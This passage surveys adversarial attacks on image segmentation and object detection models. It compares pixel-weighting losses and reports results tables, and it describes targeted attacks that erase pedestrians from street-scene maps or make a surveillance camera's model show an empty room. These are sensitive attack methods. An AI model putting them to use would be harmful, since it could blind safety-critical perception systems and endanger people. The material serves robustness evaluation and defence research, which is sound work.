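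| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The last column is a control, for which Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each perturbation and averaged the scores over three shuffles. A shuffled perturbation contains the same numbers, so it has the same largest change and the same $L_2$ length, but it had almost no effect. The damage therefore depends on where the changes sit in the image, and noise of the same strength would not have caused it.

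The segmentation scores are about as low as this version of the attack could push them. If three quarters of the pixels are background, labeling every object pixel as background gives the mIoU of about 3.6% worked out earlier. Labeling every object pixel as the wrong object class, with the background still correct, gives 1/21, or about 4.8%. All four FCN scores fall between these figures, which suggests that nearly all the remaining mIoU comes from the background, which DAG didn't try to change.

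The detection tests used DAG to make detectors get real objects wrong and left the background alone, so they do not measure how easily DAG could create phantom objects on empty road or sky. A low mAP also does not show whether a detector missed a dog or called it a train.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that detectors trained on more data are often more sensitive, because their mAP fell further. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only two pairs of detectors, and in both pairs DAG used a slightly larger perturbation on the detector with more training data.

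### How large the perturbations are

To measure size, Xie and colleagues used the root mean square change per pixel,

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\delta_k\|_2^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of pixels and $\delta_k$ is the change to the three colour values of pixel $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The averages were between 0.0025 and 0.0030 for the segmentation models and between 0.0015 and 0.0027 for the detectors. On the 0–255 scale this is roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which is certainly faint.

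The largest change to a single value can be much bigger. With steps of 0.5, it could reach 100 after 200 iterations and 75 after 150. DAG normally stops well before that. It needed an average of 32 iterations for the AlexNet FCN, 54 for the VGG-16 FCN and, among detectors trained on VOC 2007, 47 for ZFNet and 41 for VGG-16. It failed to converge on fewer than 1% of images. A run of 54 iterations could change a value by up to 27, though the largest change in the paper's example photograph was below 10. These averages give little support to the paper's claim that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation models, since the VGG-16 FCN took the most iterations of the four.

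DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, so its scores are hard to compare with those of most later attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), for example, tests detectors under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so a more robust detector keeps a higher mAP. Under DAG, a more robust detector might receive a larger perturbation and end up with the same mAP as a weak one, in which case the perturbation size is more informative than the mAP.

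Rony and colleagues made this comparison for segmentation, using a variant of DAG that pushes each pixel towards its strongest wrong class instead of a random one. For each attack, they recorded the largest change to any pixel value needed to mislabel at least 99% of the pixels. The table gives the median on the 0–255 scale, counting a failed attack as 255. The PGD attack used the ordinary classification loss and searched for the smallest perturbation limit that worked. ALMA prox, their own attack, gives every pixel an adjustable weight.

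| Model and dataset | PGD | DAG | ALMA prox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, PASCAL VOC | 80.10 | 5.69 | 0.32 |
| HRNet, PASCAL VOC | 152.08 | 8.80 | 0.51 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 255 | 6.30 | 0.24 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 255 | 8.83 | 0.33 |

DAG did far better than PGD here and needed fewer forward passes, averaging 63 against 520. Some of its advantage probably comes from using logits rather than from the active set, because PGD with a logit-based loss did much better on all four models (its median for DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL VOC was 7.22). But DAG's perturbations were still 17 to 27 times larger than those of ALMA prox. Rony and colleagues explain that DAG accumulates gradients until it meets its stopping rule and never tries to shrink the perturbation. Using DAG to estimate how much change these models can withstand would therefore give a large overestimate.

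The results also show that DAG works on models newer than those of 2017. SegFormer, a transformer published in 2021, was no safer in practice, since a median change of 8.83 is still hard to see.

Changes this small may not survive being saved in an ordinary image file, which stores whole numbers. Rony and colleagues point out that none of the attacks they tested, including DAG, produces valid 8-bit images. For the VGG-16 detector trained on VOC 2007, the average $p$ of 0.0015 corresponds to a root mean square of about 0.22 per colour value. At least four fifths of the entries in such a perturbation must be smaller than 0.5, and rounding to whole numbers would erase them. Xie and colleagues report that clipping pixel values to the range 0–255 has little effect, but clipping does not remove fractions. An attacker who had to save the image as a normal file would need to check that the rounded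 version still worked.

### Transfer to other models

Xie and colleagues then tested perturbations made on one model against another that differed in training set, architecture or task. Selected results follow, again in percent mIoU or mAP. "Larger set" means the larger of the two training sets in the white-box tests, and DeepLab is a segmentation model not used in the attack. The clean scores in the last two rows differ from the earlier ones because these tests used a different set of 687 images.

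| Perturbation made on | Tested on | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Same architecture, larger set | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Same architecture, larger set | 72.07 | 48.05 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | Same architecture, larger set | 67.09 | 16.36 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, VGG-16 | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 76.11 | 73.98 |
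| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | FCN, VGG-16 | 54.87 | 43.06 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 68.88 | 56.33 |

Perturbations transferred well between versions of the same architecture, but the larger training sets in the first two rows include all the images in the smaller ones. A fairer test used two ZFNet detectors with no training images in common. Perturbations made for one detector still lowered the other's mAP, from 56.03% to 25.40% in one direction and from 58.70% to 30.41% in the other, so shared training images can't be the main explanation.

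A shared backbone seems to matter more for transfer than a shared task. Perturbations from the VGG-16 segmentation model lowered the VGG-16 detector's score by about 12.5 points, while those from the ZFNet detector lowered it by only about 3 in the main test. Perturbations had little effect when both the backbone and the architecture changed. One likely reason for the weak transfer is that DAG stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate, when many of its targets may be only barely misclassified. A slightly different model could easily classify them correctly.

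Adding together perturbations made on different networks helped fool all of them. Xie and colleagues reasoned that if a perturbation made on network A hardly affects network B, and one made on B hardly affects A, then their sum should fool both. They describe such perturbations as roughly orthogonal, though they infer this from the models' outputs. The sum of four perturbations, made on two detectors and two segmentation models, reduced all four models' scores to between 4.5% and 5.9%.

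The summed perturbations also worked better against models that DAG had not used. R-FCN, another two-stage detector, had a mAP of 78.06% on clean images with a ResNet-101 backbone. A perturbation from the ZFNet detector lowered this by 3.4 points, one from the VGG-16 detector by 5.3, and their sum by 10.8. In a separate test on only 110 images, the four-model sum lowered R-FCN's mAP from 80.20% to 64.52%.

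A shuffled sum had almost no effect, so the spatial pattern was again essential. However, the four-model sum was also larger than any of its parts. Its $p$ was 0.0040, compared with 0.0015 to 0.0029 for the parts. Without a comparison to a single perturbation enlarged to the same size, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from combining different networks.

Later researchers have mostly treated DAG as a weak black-box attack. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) makes this criticism and adds that DAG is too slow for video because it has to be run separately on every image. The paper instead trains a network to generate perturbations, which is almost 1,000 times faster. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) adds that DAG can't directly attack one-stage detectors because it relies on manipulating the RPN. This is true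 of the published version, but the loss only needs a list of targets with class scores, which a one-stage detector's anchors could in principle supply.

Transferred perturbations reduce the accuracy of transformer detectors but leave most of it intact. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which DAG had a budget of about 16 on the 0–255 scale. Perturbations made on a surrogate lowered DETR's COCO mAP from 42.1% to 28.6%. They lowered the mAP of DINO, a later detector of the same family with a stronger backbone, from 56.8% to 50.7%. Random noise with half that budget left the two detectors at 39.9% and 56.2%.

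## Which pixels should an attack on a segmentation model concentrate on?

DAG ignores pixels that the model already misclassifies, while PGD on the average loss keeps attacking them. Since 2022, several attacks have tried to improve on both. Most keep the PGD loop and change only each pixel's weight in the loss.

### What cross-entropy rewards

The ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for one pixel, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the pixel's true class. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit $u_y$ is

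$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial u_y} = -(1-p).$$

An attack raises the loss by lowering the logit of a pixel's correct class, and the pixel's influence on the perturbation is weighted by $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. A pixel at $p = 0.01$ is already misclassified but has a weight of 0.99. A correctly classified pixel at $p = 0.9$ has a weight of only 0.1, although the attacker still has to flip it.

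The imbalance gets worse as the attack succeeds. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are misclassified, with $p = 0.01$, and the other 20% are classified correctly, with $p = 0.9$. The misclassified pixels then contribute about 40 times as much to the gradient at the logits as the correct ones (0.8 × 0.99 against 0.2 × 0.1). The gradient at the image also depends on how strongly each pixel's logits react to changes in the image. But PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so where the two groups' gradients have opposite signs, the misclassified pixels will usually determine the sign of the sum.

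Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. Lowering the correct-class probability $p$ of an already misclassified pixel from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss but doesn't change the segmentation map. This hardly matters for a classifier, because the attack is finished once the single output is wrong.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked the loss during attacks on a PSPNet and found that misclassified pixels dominated it. They suggest judging progress by the share of misclassified pixels, since the loss can keep rising while that share stays the same.

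### Weights for correct and wrong pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, splits the loss into two sums. With $P^T$ for the pixels that are currently correct, $P^F$ for those that are wrong and $L_i$ for the cross-entropy of pixel $i$, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\frac{1-\lambda(t)}{|I|}\sum_{i \in P^T} L_i + \frac{\lambda(t)}{|I|}\sum_{i \in P^F} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

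At the first step, $\lambda$ is zero and only the correctly classified pixels count. By the last step, $\lambda$ is almost one half and all pixels count nearly equally.

Gu and colleagues argue that an attack should return to misclassified pixels because, if it ignores them, nothing in the loss keeps them misclassified and they can become correct again after a few steps. They describe DAG as roughly the case $\lambda = 0$. In their tests, increasing $\lambda$ during the attack worked better than fixing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and two nonlinear schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

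With this schedule, though, wrong pixels still start to dominate fairly early. In a run of 100 steps, the wrong pixel at $p = 0.01$ influences the attack more than the correct one at $p = 0.9$ from step 20 onwards. SegPGD delays this dominance and then weakens it.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to SegPGD's hard split because a pixel's weight jumps when its predicted class changes, which can make the gradient swing back and forth between steps. They measured the change in the gradient from step to step on DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation model. It grew over 100 steps with SegPGD but stayed steady with CosPGD.

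CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's vector of class probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For segmentation this simplifies to

$$w = \frac{p}{\|\mathbf{p}\|_2}.$$

The weight is close to 1 for a confident correct pixel and close to 0 for a confident wrong one. If a single other class holds the rest of the probability, the pulls in the example become about 0.010 for the wrong pixel and 0.099 for the correct one. (These figures treat the weight as a constant within each step. The published formula takes the gradient of the whole product, which near $p = 0$ behaves like $-p \log p$. Read literally, that would push a pixel at $p = 0.01$ back towards its true class.)

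A smooth weight also suits tasks where no output is simply right or wrong, such as estimating motion between video frames, and Agnihotri and colleagues use CosPGD there too.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the attacks on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255. After 100 steps, DeepLabV3 had an mIoU of 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD. PGD and SegPGD both tended to turn most of the map into one class that was present in the image. The region that belonged to that class therefore stayed correct, which accounted for some of the remaining mIoU. In the example shown in the paper, CosPGD changed that region as well.

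These gaps need some caution, because the results for plain PGD differ between two papers by about as much as the results for PGD and SegPGD differ within one of them. Gu and colleagues also ran 100 steps of PGD on a DeepLabV3 trained on PASCAL VOC, with the same budget and step size, and got 2.85%.

### A loss with a ceiling, and a mask

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, replace the loss itself. Their first choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Between the model's prediction and the true label it works out to

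$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p\log p - (1+p)\log(1+p)\,\big],$$

which never exceeds $\log 2$, however wrong the pixel is. The pull on the true logit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}.$$

This shrinks to zero as $p$ does. The wrong pixel at $p = 0.01$ now has a gradient of magnitude 0.023, and the correct one at $p = 0.9$ has 0.034. Croce and colleagues point out that the same property would be a serious defect in an attack on a classifier, where a confident prediction that the attacker wanted to change might give no gradient.

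Their second choice is masked cross-entropy, which counts a pixel only while the model classifies it correctly:

$$L_{\mathrm{masked}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p).$$

This is SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, the setting that Gu and colleagues rejected. Croce and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that pixels may flip back and the attack may oscillate.

A third loss is for attackers who care about mIoU. mIoU depends on all the test images together, so an attack on one image can't optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues use an upper bound instead. If $TP_s$, $FP_s$ and $FN_s$ are the true positives, false positives and false negatives for class $s$, and $N_s = TP_s + FN_s$ is the number of pixels that really belong to it, then

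$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class $s$. Its average over the classes is a sum over correctly classified pixels, with each pixel of class $s$ weighted in proportion to $1/N_s$, and this sum can be split into one term per image. The balanced version of the masked loss therefore divides each pixel's term by the number of pixels of its class in the training set, so that the attack doesn't use information from the test set. If road pixels outnumber pedestrian pixels by 99 to 1, each pedestrian pixel counts as much as 99 road pixels.

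### Choosing the confidence level

TsallisPGD, the attack that Matyasko and colleagues introduced in 2026, has a parameter $q$ that controls which pixels pull hardest. Its loss is

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p} = -p^{-q} = p^{1-q}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{p}\right).$$

The last factor is the derivative of cross-entropy, so the new loss multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$. The gradient with respect to the true logit then has size $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. As $q$ approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 1 and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ the loss is $1-p$ and the gradient has size $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 (0.01 × 0.99) for the misclassified pixel and 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for the correctly classified one. The correct pixel's gradient is now about 9 times larger, whereas under cross-entropy the misclassified pixel's was about 10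 times larger.

To find the value of $p$ with the strongest pull, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[(1-q)\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = \frac{1-q}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The peak is at 0.5 for $q = 0$, at 0.75 for $q = -2$ and at 0.8 for $q = -3$. Matyasko and colleagues derive the same result from a lower bound on the gradient over all the logits.

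The table gives the pulls of the two pixels and of a third that is barely classified correctly, again assuming that one other class has all the remaining probability.

| Loss | Wrong, p = 0.01 | Barely correct, p = 0.6 | Confident, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.099 |
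| Jensen-Shannon | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.000001 | 0.086 | 0.073 |

In every row, the barely correct pixel contributes a larger gradient than the confident one. Papers in this area often describe their weights as favouring confident pixels, and the weights do, but the gradient also contains the factor $1-p$, which shrinks as confidence grows. None of these losses gives a pixel at $p = 0.9$ a larger gradient than cross-entropy does. They can only reduce the gradients of other pixels, which is still useful because PGD ignores the overall size of the gradient.

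Matyasko and colleagues tried six fixed values of $q$ from −3 to 1 on three models trained to resist attacks, and no single value was always best. On PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy was lowest with $q = 0.5$ at a budget of 4/255, $q = 0$ at 8/255 and $q = -1$ at 12/255. The best values were the same on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. Larger budgets seem to favour a lower $q$, which gives less weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Croce and colleagues offer a plausible reason for a similar pattern in their own results, where masking worked better at larger budgets. A large budget lets the attack push pixels far past the decision boundary, so it can safely ignore them afterwards, whereas with a small budget many pixels stay close to the boundary and can cross back if ignored.

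The choice of $q$ matters much more at the largest budget than at the smallest. At 4/255 on PASCAL VOC, all six values left the accuracy between 88.8% and 90.0%, and plain cross-entropy lowered it more than the three negative values did. At 12/255, accuracy was 52.4% with cross-entropy and 31.5% with $q = -1$.

TsallisPGD therefore changes $q$ during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues compared six linear schedules on validation images and picked the one that runs from −2 to 1. With this schedule, the attack first concentrates most on pixels with $p = 0.75$, then gradually shifts towards pixels with $p$ near zero.

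### The attacks at 300 steps each

To compare the losses fairly, Matyasko and colleagues ran all the attacks with the same optimiser, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They combined it with a technique from Croce and colleagues called radius reduction. The attack runs the first 30% of its steps with twice the permitted perturbation budget, the next 30% with one and a half times that budget, and the rest with the permitted budget, clipping the perturbation each time the budget shrinks. Croce and colleagues had found that attacks run at the permitted budget sometimes got stuck, and that radius reduction worked better than more steps or new random starts in almost every case they tried.

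Every attack ran for 300 steps in each of 21 settings (seven models at three budgets each). The table shows a selection. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU under attack, in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Robust" marks models trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | Cityscapes, PSPNet, 0.25/255 | Cityscapes, robust PSPNet, 1/255 | PASCAL VOC, PSPNet, 0.5/255 | PASCAL VOC, robust UPerNet, 12/255 | ADE20K, robust UPerNet, 8/255 | ADE20K, robust Segmenter, 12/255 | Average rank, all 21 settings |
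|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.1 / 12.9 | 16.2 / 6.4 | 23.1 / 11.2 | 53.1 / 23.2 | 35.2 / 8.9 | 19.8 / 3.9 | 5.95 / 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 14.1 / 9.2 | 12.4 / 5.8 | 8.3 / 3.3 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 28.4 / 7.2 | 10.4 / 2.0 | 4.05 / 3.52 |
| CosPGD | 7.9 / 5.8 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 34.6 / 12.6 | 27.6 / 7.0 | 9.6 / 2.0 | 2.81 / 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0 / 6.5 | 3.8 / 1.8 | 7.7 / 4.2 | 38.4 / 15.2 | 28.4 / 7.3 | 10.7 / 2.1 | 3.71 / 3.86 |
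| Masked | 6.5 / 5.0 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 1.5 | 31.5 / 10.1 | 28.5 / 7.5 | 9.8 / 2.1 | 2.43 / 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2 / 5.6 | 4.1 / 2.1 | 4.3 / 1.7 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 27.5 / 7.1 | 9.1 / 2.0 | 1.38 / 1.57 |

TsallisPGD has the best average rank and was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings on accuracy and in 13 on mIoU. But the gap between it and the best other attack is often less than one percentage point, and each attack had a single random start, so some of these differences could be chance. On Cityscapes, the masked loss did better in several settings. Dropping plain cross-entropy matters much more than which alternative replaces it.

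The optimiser also matters a great deal. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD with ordinary PGD steps, but ran their own losses with APGD and radius reduction. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, they reported 56.6% accuracy under CosPGD and 31.5% under the masked loss, a gap of 25 points. Matyasko and colleagues later used the same optimiser for both and found a gap of 3 points, so most of the masked loss's apparent advantage over CosPGD in that setting had come from the optimiser.

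The optimiser may also explain why Gu and colleagues found that masking worked badly. Their steps of 0.01 were about a third of the perturbation budget, large enough to make ignored pixels correctly classified again. APGD can reduce its step size during the attack, and with APGD the masked loss ranked above SegPGD.

### Keeping the worst of several attacks

Since no weighting is best in every case, an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each image. Suppose one attack cuts accuracy to 10% on one image and 30% on another, while a second attack does the reverse. Each attack averages 20%, but keeping the lower accuracy for each image gives 10%. A robustness test is meant to measure the worst an attacker could do, so 10% is the better estimate.

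The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) of Croce and colleagues combines three runs of 300 steps, one each for the Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced masked losses. To minimize pixel accuracy, the best attack can be chosen separately for each image. This doesn't work for mIoU, because changing the attack on one image changes the totals for whole classes, so the best choice for each image depends on the choices for all the others. For mIoU, SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest score on the full test set. It then goes through the images in random order, switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU, and repeats until nothing improves, usually within 5 to 10 rounds. This finds a good combination but not necessarily the best one.

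On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, the three attacks individually reduced the robust UPerNet's mIoU to 41.3%, 40.6% and 38.4%, and SEA reduced it to 34.6%. Across all of Croce and colleagues' tests, SEA lowered accuracy by up to 17.2 points more than SegPGD did, and mIoU by up to 10.3 points more. SEA benefits from using 900 steps in total against SegPGD's 300, and also from a different optimiser. Croce and colleagues tested a larger budget of 500 steps and found that the gains didn't justify the extra computation.

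The balanced loss contributes most to the mIoU results, with the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of 18 settings. Matyasko and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, but the two papers appear to have tested the same three robust UPerNet and Segmenter models, with nearly identical clean scores. The balanced loss reached a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings, for example 6.7% against 9.7% on PASCAL VOC at 12/255. TsallisPGD's lead on mIoU therefore holds only among attacks that treat all classes alike. A Tsallis loss with class weights might do better still, but neither paper tests one.

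All three attacks in SEA follow gradients, so a defence that hides or scrambles the gradients could look stronger than it is. The standard ensemble for classifiers includes a black-box attack to catch this, but Croce and colleagues left designing one for segmentation to future work.

### Starting with the uncertain pixels

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, take the opposite order from TsallisPGD. Their attack, EroSeg, begins with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and works up to the more confident ones. The threshold rises at each step $t$ according to

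$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\ \beta = 0.8.$$

EroSeg also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

The reasoning is that uncertain pixels, often near the edges of objects, are easy to flip to another class, while confident pixels get support from their surroundings. Once the attack has corrupted the edges, the interior loses that support and the error can spread inwards. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect.

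That test is weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits scales with $1 - p$, which is zero at $p = 1$. An attack restricted to those pixels therefore has almost no gradient to follow, and would give the same result whether or not the pixels were hard to flip. A loss based on logit differences, like DAG's, keeps its gradient there and would have made a better test.

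The two approaches are also more similar than their descriptions suggest. TsallisPGD initially puts the most weight on pixels with $p = 0.75$, which is inside the range where EroSeg begins. EroSeg's threshold rises to 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and above 0.99 after four. From then on, EroSeg is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. The main difference is that TsallisPGD later moves towards pixels with a low $p$, including misclassified ones, while EroSeg adds the last confident pixels.

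Song and colleagues compared EroSeg with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD (another attack that weights regions of the image differently) on PASCAL VOC, using between 3 and 50 steps. EroSeg produced the lowest mIoU throughout, below 3% by the tenth step. They didn't test it against the masked losses, SEA or TsallisPGD. Some of its lead may come from the object weights, because background is only one of the 21 classes in mIoU and an attack can lower mIoU more by targeting the other 20. The balanced masked loss also takes advantage of this.

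EroSeg is meant mainly for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Song and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with each attack in turn, then tested the models against CW (a classifier attack), 10-step PGD and 20-step PGD. The table shows mIoU for DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC after training with seven-step attacks.

| Attack used in training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
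|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.23 | 12.91 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| PGD | 65.84 | 52.63 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
| SegPGD | 67.94 | 52.26 | 36.86 | 24.55 |
| CosPGD | 66.07 | 51.57 | 37.22 | 25.08 |
| RP-PGD | 69.28 | 52.77 | 39.06 | 26.01 |
| EroSeg | 71.49 | 54.62 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

EroSeg scored highest under every attack tested, for both models and both datasets, but by small margins. The paper reports an average of 34.00% for EroSeg and 31.53% for "existing methods", but the second figure is the mean of all four other methods. The best of them, RP-PGD, averages 32.7%, so EroSeg's lead over it is about 1.3 points, or about 1.1 with three-step training. The larger benefit for this model may be on clean images, where EroSeg scored 2.2 points higher than RP-PGD and 5.7 higher than PGD.

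The models also lost about a third of their mIoU between 10 and 20 steps of PGD, so more steps would probably have lowered it further. A stronger attack such as SEA could lower all these scores and might change how the models rank.

### The smallest change that works

All the EroSeg tests used a budget of 8/255, far more than an undefended model can withstand. In the comparison by Matyasko and colleagues, the better attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended PSPNets to 0.2% or less at 1/255. Testing at 8/255 can therefore measure how quickly an attack succeeds, but it gives little information about how much change the model can withstand.

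Minimum-perturbation attacks don't require choosing a budget. ALMA prox, Rony and colleagues' attack that needed much smaller changes than DAG, looks for the smallest $\|\delta\|_\infty$ at which at least 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong. It sets one constraint per pixel, which is met when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true one. A full-size Cityscapes image has about two million of these constraints.

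ALMA prox gives each pixel's constraint its own multiplier, which sets how much the pixel counts in the loss. The multiplier can grow while the pixel is still classified correctly and shrink once it is misclassified by a safe margin. The attack therefore adjusts each pixel's weight as it runs instead of following a fixed rule about confidence. It also gradually drops the pixels that are hardest to misclassify, up to the 1% that it may leave correct, because their multipliers would otherwise keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation.

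After each gradient step on the constraints, a second step shrinks the perturbation. It finds the limit $\beta$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta_\beta - \delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\beta,$$

where $\delta_\beta$ is $\delta$ with every entry clipped to the range from $-\beta$ to $\beta$, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to SegPGD's) sets how hard to shrink. The best $\beta$ is the one at which clipping removes a total of $\lambda$ from the entries. With $\lambda = 4$, for example, a perturbation of (5, 3, 1) becomes (2, 2, 1), because clipping at 2 removes 3 from the first entry and 1 from the second. Only the largest entries shrink, and they are the only ones that affect the $L_\infty$ norm.

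A fixed-budget attack scores a model at only one budget. ALMA prox finds how small a change it needs to fool the model on each image, so an evaluator can work out the share of images on which the attack fails at any budget. It fooled a DeepLabV3+ on every Cityscapes validation image with a change of less than 0.55/255. DAG needed 8/255 for about three quarters of the images and 24/255 for 99%. The model's mIoU was 2.1% at 0.55/255, whereas one of the early studies that led to the belief that segmentation models resist attack had reported about 50% at 1/255.

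The distances also show when an attack is unreliable. FMN, a classifier attack that Rony and colleagues adapted, had a median distance of 1.97/255 on the same model but an average of 96.57/255. It found very small perturbations for about half of the images, but it failed completely on about 35%, which raised the average because each failure counts as 255/255.

Because of the 99% rule, the measure does not show how small a change could hide one pedestrian, and a model could look robust only because a few per cent of its pixels, in an unimportant patch of sky, were hard to flip. Each distance is only an upper limit, since a better attack might find a smaller change. Croce and colleagues adapted their own attacks to this task and report that these attacks beat ALMA prox by a large margin on robust models, so the ALMA prox distances for those models are probably too high.

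## Can an attacker choose what the segmentation map shows?

For most of the segmentation attacks described so far, any wrong class is a success. To choose what the map shows, an attacker has to make the model assign a particular class to every pixel, and for most pixels that is the class they already have.

### Removing the pedestrians from one image

Fischer and colleagues wanted to remove pedestrians from the segmentation maps of Cityscapes street scenes. To build a target map, they took the model's prediction on the clean image and gave each "person" pixel the class of the nearest pixel with a different prediction. A pedestrian standing in front of a building might become building at the top and pavement at the bottom. All other pixels kept their predicted class. Targeted PGD then reduced the loss against this target map.

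At a budget of about 10 on the 0–255 scale, the attack hid more than 85% of the person pixels in the validation images, while more than 97% of the other pixels kept their class.

Fischer and colleagues also removed the finished perturbation everywhere except on the pedestrians. At the larger budgets, most person pixels still disappeared from the segmentation map. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from changes to the pedestrians' own pixels, unlike in Nakka and Salzmann's indirect attacks, which left the targeted objects untouched.

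### One perturbation for every image

An attacker who has to compute a new perturbation for each video frame may be too slow. Metzen and colleagues therefore looked for a universal perturbation $\Xi$, which they compute once and add to any image. They ran targeted PGD on $m$ training images together and averaged the gradients:

$$\Xi^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left\{ \Xi^{(n)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left( \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x J\big(f(x^{(k)} + \Xi),\, y^{\mathrm{target},k}\big) \right) \right\}.$$

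It wasn't obvious that this could work, because a perturbation already has to control many outputs within a single image, and now the same one had to work across thousands of images. To reduce conflicts between these outputs, Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the model gave it the desired class with a confidence above 0.75. Later researchers used similar masked losses for untargeted attacks.

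They tried two kinds of target. The first is the same map for every image. It would suit an attack on a stationary surveillance camera, where the attacker wants the model to keep outputting the map of an empty room during a burglary. Cityscapes has no images from stationary cameras, so they set a harder task and used the map of one arbitrary street scene as the target for all the others.

The second is a dynamic target, which suits a moving camera. The attacker removes the pedestrians from each image's segmentation map and fills the gaps by the nearest-pixel rule. The attacker computes these targets only for the training images. On a new image, the attacker adds the perturbation without running the model first.

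Pedestrians cover a small part of most street scenes, so an ordinary average over pixels mostly rewards leaving the map alone. Metzen and colleagues therefore weighted the two groups of pixels separately:

$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\left\{ \omega \sum_{i \in I_o} J_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(x)_i, y_i^{\mathrm{target}}\big) + (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in I_{bg}} J_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(x)_i, y_i^{\mathrm{target}}\big) \right\},$$

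where $I_o$ contains the pixels to change and $I_{bg}$ the pixels to preserve. At $\omega = 0.5$ this is half the ordinary loss, and at $\omega = 0.9999$ each pedestrian pixel counts 9,999 times as much as a background pixel. The table shows the effect on unseen validation images at a budget of 10.

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 41% | 96% |
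| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
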